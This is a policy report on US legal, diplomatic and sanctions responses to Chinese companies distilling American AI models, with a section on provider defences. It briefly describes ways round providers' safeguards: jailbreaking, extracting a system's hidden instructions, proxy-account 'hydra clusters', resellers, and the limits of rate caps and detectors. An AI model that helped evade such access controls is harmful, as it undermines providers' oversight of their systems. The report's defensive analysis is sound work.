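As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have sued a competitor for distilling its model. The nearest dispute may be *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, in which one medical AI company accused another of tricking its system into revealing hidden instructions, which is different from training on its answers. *Defending the Algorithm* (2026), a DRI article for defence lawyers, lists the case among the first AI cases on terms of service, computer access and trade secrets. Sokhansanj mentions an unnamed trade-secret suit over similar trickery that settled before the court considered the merits.

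Henderson and Lemley suggest that one reason for the laboratories' caution is that they collect text from websites whose owners may forbid it, and so benefit if courts refuse to enforce such bans. DRI's list also includes *Reddit v. Anthropic*, in which Anthropic is the defendant. If Anthropic persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly against a distiller, Reddit and other website owners could use the ruling against Anthropic. A suit against a Chinese company would also raise the problem of collecting any damages.

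### What new legislation would have to add

Congress would first have to choose which act to prohibit. A law against deceptive access could make it illegal to obtain an AI service under a false identity or after a ban, and to knowingly buy answers from someone who did. This would settle the doubts about the hacking law and cover laboratories that use resellers to hide their identity. It would not affect a start-up that uses its own name or a researcher who downloads published answers. Sokhansanj favours this focus on access, along with legal protection for companies that share information about distillers.

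A law against training on a rival's answers without permission would go much further. It would give AI companies a right over their models' outputs that they don't have under copyright law. Legislators would have to define a competing model and decide whether to exempt research. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers people who never agreed to the company's terms, because the main gap in contract law is that it doesn't bind them. Henderson and Lemley think legislators should decide which uses of AI to restrict, rather than companies through their own terms.

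Either kind of law would need penalties larger than a refund of the distiller's fees. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a pending House bill that would have the government publicly name distillers and allow sanctions against them, without a lab first having to win a lawsuit. To use export controls instead, Congress would have to extend them to remote access, as another pending bill proposes.

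In May, Anthropic asked for a law against "distillation attacks." Its effect would depend on how Congress defined an attack. A law based on Anthropic's September definition, which requires secrecy, would not cover a start-up that openly trains a competing model on Claude's answers, although the start-up would still be breaking its contract.

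## What has the US government done about distillation?

By early December 2026 the US government had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, warned other governments about them and threatened sanctions. It does not appear to have punished anyone for distillation, and Congress had not passed a law against it. The strongest measure in force was a Commerce Department rule of 19 November, which limits the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, whether or not they have distilled a rival's model.

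### The April memorandum

On 23 April Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments a memo (NSTM-4) on "adversarial distillation". He used the term for industrial-scale campaigns in which foreign organisations, mainly in China, extract the capabilities of American frontier models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, they do this through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (wording a query so that the model ignores its restrictions). That description would not cover an American company that distilled Claude, or probably a foreign company that used a single account in its own name.

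Kratsios wrote that the copies do not fully match the originals but can do about as well on selected benchmarks at a lower cost. He also warned that distillers can strip out security measures and the mechanisms meant to keep a model's answers truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his argument that abilities gained this way may not last because detection is improving. He named no companies in the memo, as Defense One (2026) noted, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already named some publicly.

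The memo contains four commitments:

- to tell American AI companies which foreign actors are distilling their models, and how;
- to help those companies coordinate their defences with one another;
- to develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping distillation;
- to "explore a range of measures" for holding foreign actors accountable.

None of the memo's commitments binds distillers. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* described the memo as a policy statement, not an executive order or a regulation, and noted that it came with no sanctions or Entity List additions. Only the last commitment concerns punishment, and it is only to explore measures, which an agency can do for years without adopting any. Lawfare's commentators enjoyed the "governmental fist-shaking" but doubted that it would frighten Chinese laboratories.

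An analyst from the Law Reform Institute, writing for Just Security, defended the vague wording. The analyst argued that the government can offer to withhold a penalty in return for verifiable promises to stop, but would have nothing to bargain with if the penalty were automatic. Sanctions can work this way, but only if the companies believe the threat. The analyst conceded that America's disappointing record on Chinese theft of intellectual property gives them some reason to doubt it.

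Antitrust law, the subject of one of Anthropic's requests in June, was an obstacle to the commitment on coordination. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They limited this exchange because they were unsure what competitors may tell each other, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. A White House memo cannot change antitrust law, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can say how they interpret it. They did so for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a similar protection the following year. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for an equivalent statement on distillation.

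### Warnings abroad and threats at home

The next day, 24 April, the State Department reportedly instructed American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. Diplomatic warnings have no legal force, but the United States needs other governments' help to close down the resellers that supply Chinese laboratories from outside China.

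China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that President Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi Jinping before his planned visit to Beijing in mid-May.

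The administration was blunter in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but he defended open-weight models and wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". He called it unacceptable to use "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology. Bessent wrote that when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounts to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Axios reported.

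The Entity List restricts only what suppliers can send to a company. Blocking sanctions go further by freezing any property the company has under US jurisdiction and forbidding Americans to do business with it. The sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency.

Both powers already exist, so Bessent did not have to wait for Congress. A newsletter reported on 15 October that the government had not listed any company over distillation, and the government appears not to have done so by early December.

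### The September advisory

The government's most detailed public accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA (National Security Agency), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. By July, Anthropic had publicly accused only the first four. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

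Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. That partly supports Amodei's claim that an authoritarian state backs these operations, although the government could have known about them without backing them.

An advisory does not require anyone to act. This one gives companies information they can use to defend themselves, as Kratsios had promised in April, and puts the accusation on record in the name of three security agencies. It may also give later penalties a firmer basis than a post on X.

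China's commerce ministry replied the next day with much the same arguments as in July. China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Any penalty therefore risks retaliation, which may help explain why the administration had stopped at threats.

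### The House bill on model theft

The most developed bill on distillation is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. It would have the government investigate distillers, name them in public and consider penalties. The bill's term for distillation is a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

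- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

The bill's definition of an attack is much broader than Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, because it requires neither secrecy nor scale. Suppose a start-up in Paris opens an account in its own name and trains a small competing model on a few thousand of Claude's answers. That breaks Anthropic's terms, so it counts as an attack under the bill. The start-up could also face the bill's penalties, since an "entity of concern" includes any foreign company that carries out such an attack, wherever it is based. An American start-up that did the same would face no penalties under the bill, which covers only foreign distillers.

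The bill protects only closed models with American owners. It would not cover Thinking Machines' use of data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, both because Thinking Machines is American and because Kimi K2.5 is a Chinese open-weight model.

Huizenga's text would also let officials infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of several accounts together, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in February. Under the bill, officials could act on them without first persuading a court.

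The bill classifies resellers as "fraudulent account network providers" if they knowingly sell access to users whom a model's owner has excluded by location. It exempts services that disguise a user's location so that people in China can reach the internet and express themselves freely. Without this exemption, the bill might have covered ordinary VPN companies.

If Congress passed the bill, the main steps would be:

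1. Within 180 days, the State Department would work with other agencies to determine who had distilled American models, which resellers had helped and whether any foreign government had assisted them.
2. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would report to Congress and publish advice on defences. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add distillers and resellers to the Entity List, along with affiliates in which they own at least half.
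3. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
4. The president could impose blocking sanctions on anyone the government had identified, but would not have to.

The introduced version of the bill requires the committee to vote only on attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its assessment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department used all 180 days, it would finish on 30 June, and the committee would have to vote by 30 July on attacks from a single month. The public list also covers attacks from the previous year, but no earlier. On the same schedule, a company that had stopped by early June 2026, when the first Alibaba campaign ended, could stay off the list. Only the optional sanctions clearly reach older conduct. Perhaps the drafters wanted to give companies a reason to stop, or perhaps they didn't notice how much the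 dates exclude.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it on 22 April as part of a package on export controls, so some of these details may have changed. The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, promised to keep working on laws to restrict China's access to American technology through distillation. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed attaching the whole bill to a larger one, apparently the House version of the annual defence bill. H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law by early December.

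In May, Anthropic asked for a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, which the bill would not do even if it passed. The introduced version defines an attack but does not make it a crime or give Anthropic a new right to sue. Its criminal penalties apply to anyone who violates the sanctions, such as an American company that pays a blocked laboratory.

### The Senate's defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, so members often attach other measures to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version for fiscal 2027 to the full Senate on 15 June. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text, which mentions distillation by name in section 1651. That section would tighten an existing restriction on the Pentagon's use of certain AI and add the products of ten Chinese companies to it, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu AI (Z.ai)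 and MiniMax. The bill calls the last of these "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", wording that seems to come from a news article.

The section also covers "derivative models", defined as those "derived in whole or in material part from another artificial intelligence model". The listed ways of deriving a model include distillation, fine-tuning, merging with another model and quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory). Section 1651 would therefore keep American models trained on Chinese ones out of the Pentagon, whereas Amodei wants to stop Chinese companies from training on American models.

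Thinking Machines' Inkling might be such a model because of its Kimi data, depending on how officials interpret "in material part". O'Brien reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model. That product would be a clearer case. The section's only effect on a Chinese laboratory that distilled Claude would be to deny it a customer it was unlikely to have.

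Section 1634 of the same bill might do more about the distillation Anthropic complains of, although it does not use the word. It would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about any attempt to acquire sensitive information or intellectual property relating to their models without permission, and to report acute risks to national security within 72 hours. Contractors would probably have to report a big distillation campaign, so the Pentagon would receive reports that companies now share voluntarily. But the duty would apply only to companies that have or are seeking Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million, and it might not cover Anthropic, which the Pentagon has blacklisted.

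Senators Schiff and Banks also tried to attach their July proposal on information sharing to the defence bill. The Congressional Record prints it as amendment 6561, which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table". Here the phrase means that the amendment had been filed and was awaiting consideration, not that it had been rejected.

Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. None of these provisions becomes law until the House and Senate agree on a single text and the president signs it.

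### The November chip rule

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November addresses Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, the gap in the chip controls that Anthropic complained about in May. The *New York Times*, for instance, reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The House had tried to close the gap in January, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department eventually acted through its own rule, which requires licences where advanced American chips in overseas data centres would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The interim final rule is already binding, but the department can still revise it.

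The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described the likely effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay, which began before the new rule, partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into 2027.

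The rule mainly affects pre-training, which takes far more computing power than training on copied answers. A lab that loses its rented chips may have to make its next base model smaller or wait longer for it. It could still find enough chips to train an existing model on Claude's answers, and the rule doesn't stop it from buying those answers through a reseller.

The rule might even make distillation more attractive to companies that are short of computing power. But Anthropic says large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. A company with a weak base model also gains less from training on a stronger model's answers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Either way, the rule does far more to meet Amodei's request about chips than his request about distillation.

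The November rule only partly meets the chip request. It makes it harder to rent chips outside China but does not end sales of powerful chips to China, which Amodei wanted to stop. The Commerce Department had loosened its policy on those sales in January. The Next Web reported that the department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began to judge each application on its merits.

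### The autumn summits

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn but announced no agreement on distillation. After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November the two presidents met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The new dialogue could cover distillation, but the two governments do not yet agree that there is a problem to address.

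### Anthropic's requests and the government's response

| What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | What the government had done by early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| An end to sales of powerful chips to China | Eased the review of some chip sales in January | Licensing policy |
| Action against workarounds such as renting chips abroad | Required licences from 19 November | Binding rule |
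| A law stating that distillation attacks are illegal | Passed none; H.R. 8283 would define attacks but not outlaw them | Proposal only |
| Punishment and deterrence of distillers | Named six companies and threatened sanctions and Entity List additions; no penalty known | None |
| Help for companies to share information | Promised it in NSTM-4 and issued the September advisory | Policy statement and advice |
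| Clearer antitrust rules for that sharing | Schiff and Banks proposed an exemption, which had not become law | Proposal only |
| Mandatory safety testing of capable models | Trump revived a pre-release safety review in June, according to PPC Land | Presidential order |

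## Could penalties on foreign companies be enforced?

The United States could probably make distillation more expensive for Chinese companies, but penalties alone are unlikely to stop it. Officials can cut a company off from American suppliers, customers and banks. They have much less power over the false accounts and rented servers that companies use for distillation. Alibaba has far more to lose than a start-up such as Moonshot because it does a lot of business abroad, but punishing it would also hurt more Americans and give China more reason to retaliate.

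### Proving who was behind the accounts

The government needs much less proof for a penalty than for a criminal conviction. To put a company on the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or may do so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the false accounts Anthropic described already appear to meet that standard. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a listed company usually has to persuade the same officials to remove it.

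Chinese companies have had more success against other penalties. In 2021 a federal judge suspended a ban on American investment in the phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon had offered little evidence of military links. The Pentagon then dropped the company's military designation. Alibaba is suing over its place on a Pentagon list and would probably fight a distillation penalty too.

Proving a case in court takes a long time. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under a 2022 law on trade-secret theft. Prosecutors had charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026, according to an Associated Press report, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). At a rate of one major model every six months, Moonshot could release five between the charges and the sanctions. A criminal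 case against a laboratory in Beijing would be harder, because prosecutors could not arrest anyone there.

Officials can act on secret evidence, but it will not convince the public, and they would have to share some of it to win other governments' help. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that by October, US agencies had publicly accused six Chinese companies and Anthropic had accused seven. Neither had shown how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The Entity List standard does not require that figure, but a foreign government might want it when deciding whether the problem is worth a quarrel with China.

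### Choosing the target

Account records often lead first to a proxy reseller, and resellers are the hardest targets to penalize effectively. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that resellers' servers were concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. Shops on the Chinese sites Taobao and Xianyu sell access openly, and the leading seller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales. One reseller, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses.

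A reseller that loses its accounts or its company name can start again with free software. Penalties are also harder to enforce when resellers operate abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its AI, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. CNAS suggests telling American providers to look harder at any new reseller that shares servers, staff or payment channels with one already on the Entity List. That would slow a reseller's return, but a careful one could change all three.

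A laboratory is easier to identify by name, but it can be hard to separate from its owner. Moonshot is a separate company, but Qwen is part of Alibaba. If the government penalized only the Qwen team, Alibaba could still supply it with chips and money. Penalizing Alibaba would also harm merchants and cloud customers who have nothing to do with Qwen.

Companies can also restructure to avoid restrictions. Just Security cites research by the risk-intelligence company Kharon, which found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to extend listings to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Blocking sanctions already cover such subsidiaries.

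The government could also sanction individuals, as Just Security proposes for executives, researchers and engineers directly involved in distillation campaigns. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, so evidence against individuals may exist. A researcher who hopes to work or study in the United States might fear personal sanctions more than a penalty on their employer.

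Penalties could also target investors, since a start-up with no American assets may still depend on investors who have some. The October sanctions also hit MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Ding's company seed money for a stake. The terms for one MiraclePlus fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freeze its property, restrict loans from American banks and forbid almost all transactions with it.

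### What each penalty would cost

An Entity List designation could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). But Moonshot already cannot legally buy the best chips. Since 2023, any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China has needed a licence, even if the buyer is abroad, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A designation would mainly end Moonshot's chance of a licence for somewhat older chips such as Nvidia's H200. It might not stop Moonshot or a reseller from querying American models, because the Commerce Department does not count cloud computing or a model's answers as controlled items, as CNAS concedes.

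The closest test so far is Z.ai, which the department put on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai has since released some of the strongest open-weight models, and in September the NSA named it as a distiller. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion, The Business Times reported. The listing may have slowed Z.ai, but it did not stop the company from releasing strong models. The test is imperfect because the department did not list Z.ai for distillation, so the company could not expect to get off the list by ending the practice.

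Blocking sanctions would hurt Alibaba much more than Moonshot, because Alibaba runs shopping sites and cloud data centres around the world and has many American shareholders. Foreign banks would also avoid Alibaba for fear of losing access to dollars. Moonshot would lose American customers for its paid API, and probably many others, but could still sell in China.

Losing computing power abroad would hurt Moonshot more than an Entity List designation. The rule of 19 November could already cause that loss, but a company can do plenty of distillation without exceeding the rule's threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the precision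 of its arithmetic. Linked data centres count as one, and data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train Kimi K2.5, 760 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take more than seven months to repeat that training. They would take about ten hours to train a 32-billion-parameter student on the 57.6 billion tokens in the earlier Alibaba example. The rule can therefore delay a new base model by months, but a company that already has a base model could use it for distillation while staying well below the limit.

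The American government could also ban investment in these companies. The Treasury keeps one list of companies it links to China's military or surveillance industries, and Americans may not trade their shares. If added to it, Alibaba would lose its American shareholders, while a start-up would lose potential investors but could still raise money in China or the Gulf. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to a separate list, which bars companies from defence contracts but imposes no formal sanctions, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026).

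The table gives rough estimates of what each measure would add to the restrictions that the two companies faced in early December.

| Measure | Cost to Alibaba | Cost to Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Substantial: American technology for its whole business | Modest: it already cannot buy the best chips |
| Blocking sanctions | Very large: foreign sales, banking and shareholders | Substantial: foreign customers and investors |
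| Complete loss of overseas computing | Substantial: it has other data centres in China | Very large: perhaps a year or more between major models |
| Ban on American investment | Large: existing shareholders would have to sell | Moderate: fewer possible investors |
| Stricter identity checks | Small: it can pay for better disguises | Small to moderate |

### Checking who the customers are

A ban on serving a foreign company works only if Americans can recognise that company. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Moonshot, so a legal ban would change little at Anthropic. It would matter more to cloud providers and to services such as OpenRouter, which pass a customer's queries on to many models. Companies can be fined for breaking American sanctions even if they did not know who the customer was, so a ban would give these intermediaries a strong reason to check who their customers are.

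Cloud providers currently have less reason than Anthropic to catch distillers, because they earn money whichever model their customers use. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share users' queries and answers with a model's developer, so Anthropic may see very little when a distiller uses Claude through Amazon, and Amazon has to catch it. Services such as OpenRouter also replace the customer's identity with their own, so the developer sees only another OpenRouter query. CNAS wants foreign services of this kind added to the Entity List if distillers use them and they do not check their customers properly.

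Checks would raise a distiller's costs, though perhaps not by much. If a verified account in a real person's name cost $50 on the black market, the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators would cost $1.25 million, about the same as the earlier estimate for the answers themselves. Alibaba could easily afford that. It could also send more queries through fewer accounts, but those accounts would be easier to notice.

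Honest customers would have to go through the same checks. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who submitted testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, wrote that AI companies must balance preventing misuse with ease of use. A bank can ask a new business customer for company documents without losing the customer, but a programmer who wants to try an API for an afternoon may go to a rival that doesn't ask. A common standard would therefore work better than separate efforts by each company.

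### Three plans for penalties

The most developed proposals come from CNAS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and an analyst writing in Just Security. All three favour government penalties because they think account bans alone don't deter distillers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argued in March 2026 that a distiller's expected loss is trivial compared with the value of what it takes. The three proposals differ on whom to punish first and under which law.

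Under Just Security's plan, the Commerce Department would first add three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. The president would then declare an emergency and forbid American cloud companies to sell them computing power for training. The same order would allow sanctions on resellers and individual employees. Full blocking sanctions would follow only if the laboratories continued distillation. The plan calls for clear conditions for reversing each step, to keep some bargaining power.

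In a 2 June paper, CNAS proposed starting with blocking sanctions on resellers and a ban on American companies serving the laboratories. If the laboratories did not stop, they would then face full sanctions. This order suits the evidence better because resellers' breaches are easier to prove, but resellers can also recover faster.

CNAS is inconsistent about how well its plan would work. It first presents an emergency order as a way to immediately forbid Americans from answering the laboratories' queries. Later it writes that such an order could not fully stop American companies from processing those queries unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

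IAPS also recommended the Entity List, along with sanctions under the 2022 trade-secret law that the government later used in the Ding case. Once the president identifies a company under that law, it requires at least five of twelve listed penalties. These mandatory penalties are a more credible threat than the optional sanctions in the House bill. The law also covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft, which could include resellers.

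But distillation may not be trade-secret theft. IAPS admitted its reading of the law was novel, and the Just Security analyst set the law aside partly for that reason. In a follow-up written before President Trump's visit to China in May, IAPS proposed that Congress declare that the distillers identified under the House bill had engaged in activity connected to trade-secret theft. It also urged the White House to say which powers it would use.

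IAPS's March memo also called for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to explore minimum defences for the whole industry. These would mainly help smaller model providers and cloud companies that lack Anthropic's expertise. IAPS acknowledged doubts about how much distillation helps, but thought the potential harm justified acting.

### Would a penalty change a company's behaviour?

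A penalty gives a company a reason to stop distilling only if the company expects to avoid the penalty by stopping. The November rule is a poor deterrent because it limits Moonshot's computing power abroad whether or not Moonshot distils Claude, so the government has already used one of the few threats that would deter a start-up. The government could still offer Moonshot an incentive to stop, such as a licence for overseas computing.

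Both sides would then need a way to tell whether Moonshot had kept its word. If Anthropic saw fewer suspicious queries, Moonshot might have stopped sending them or just hidden them better. Inspectors could check its training data, but Moonshot would be reluctant to let Americans examine its most valuable secrets.

Public accusations do not seem to have stopped distillation. Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba covered a campaign that began the day before the White House memo of 23 April and continued for six weeks after it. By September, Anthropic's total for Alibaba was more than five times as high, although some of the increase may have been older traffic that Anthropic discovered late. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, doubts that heavier penalties would deter a campaign the Chinese state has approved, because companies might treat the penalties as a cost of doing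 business.

Penalties also come too late for models whose weights are already public. Nobody can recall Kimi K3, and CNAS points out that other Chinese companies can distil a model that has learned from an American one. Supporters can reply that penalties are meant to deter the next campaign. Models go out of date quickly, and Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro after little more than three months. A developer also needs income to train its next model, and sanctions can reduce its income from foreign customers.

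Penalties could also affect Americans who already run Chinese models. Just Security expects that an Entity List designation would cause them little trouble, but that the later stages of its plan would cause more for businesses and governments that have built Chinese AI into their work. Under blocking sanctions, a company that runs K3 on its own computers might worry that it was using Moonshot's property.

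Such users would have some protection. The emergency powers law does not let the president ban imports of "informational materials", an exception that helped TikTok defeat restrictions in court in 2020. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers a model's weights. The Treasury could also grant a general licence, a standing permission for particular transactions. It granted one alongside the Ding sanctions, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

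### Retaliation and other countries' help

China could do little direct harm to Anthropic or OpenAI, which have hardly any business there. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals a more serious threat, because the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers use in powerful magnets. China has already used minerals to delay enforcement of American export controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, and the truce that followed suspended both the rule and the Chinese controls.

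Smaller penalties have been safer so far. China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen the following month. The five sanctioned companies were minor, however, and China would probably respond more strongly to sanctions on Alibaba. Just Security suggests reducing the risk by basing every step on documented conduct and preparing for mineral shortages.

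Other governments have cooperated with US chip export controls when the United States had enough influence over them. On 24 November the Commerce Department added seven related companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia said the same day that it would advise its data centres not to serve any of the seven, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*).

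Malaysia has strong economic reasons to help. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and that the United States was its largest foreign investor, ahead of China. But cooperation may become expensive. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled.

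The United States has less influence over the places where resellers operate. A reseller needs only a few ordinary servers, not a data centre full of American chips, and Hong Kong is under Chinese rule. CNAS recommends formal diplomatic requests and joint police work, which are more likely to succeed in Singapore than in Hong Kong. The Center for Data Innovation complains that existing law provides no diplomatic framework for coordinating such action with allies.

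### The record of chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but enforcement has been incomplete. The Supermicro case alone concerned servers worth $2.5 billion. The Information put a separate set of Nvidia chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. In February a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with a similar charge Kratsios made against Moonshot.

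The controls have still coincided with a large American advantage. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. American companies spend more, so some of that gap would exist without controls, but Moonshot's fear of losing its rented chips suggests that Chinese companies are short of chips. Imperfect enforcement can still be worthwhile if it limits a rival's access to something it needs.

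Penalties for distillation would probably work less well than chip controls. Nvidia designs most of the restricted chips, each server is expensive, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that investigators can find. The 57.6 billion tokens in the Alibaba example would take up about 230 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive. Once a laboratory has the answers, it can reuse them to train every later model, whereas smuggled chips wear out and become obsolete.

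## Can AI companies block distillation themselves?

AI companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably cannot stop it. In October 2026 Anthropic estimated that new defences had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by about 90% to 99%. That estimate appears to cover Claude's reasoning but not its ordinary answers, which Anthropic has to show to paying customers. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models.

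### Checking accounts and traffic

A provider can try to keep distillers from opening accounts. Anthropic wrote in February that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. But resellers run what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", large networks of accounts in which a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans.

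Limiting how many queries each account may send doesn't help much either. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba's operators averaged about 26 per account per day, so a limit of 100 a day would not have affected the average account. A limit of 10 would have cut the campaign by about 60%, unless the operators had opened 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000. That limit would also have made Claude useless to many honest customers, because a programmer's coding agent queries the model at every step of a task and can send hundreds of queries in an afternoon.

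Providers look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic into categories, and "behavioral fingerprinting", which looks for the habits of particular users. One of its tools detects attempts to make Claude write out reasoning for use as training data, and others look for accounts that act together.

### How many honest customers would a detector flag?

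Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers, because they vastly outnumber distillers. Suppose a provider receives 100 million honest exchanges a day, plus 640,000 from a campaign the size of the one attributed to Alibaba. Its detector catches 90% of the distiller's exchanges. The false-positive rate, the share of honest exchanges that it wrongly flags, then makes a large difference:

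| False-positive rate | Distiller's exchanges flagged per day | Honest exchanges flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 576,000 | 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 576,000 | 100,000 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 576,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

Small campaigns are much harder to find. If a distiller spread 150,000 exchanges (the total attributed to DeepSeek) over the same 45 days, and the false-positive rate was 0.1%, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

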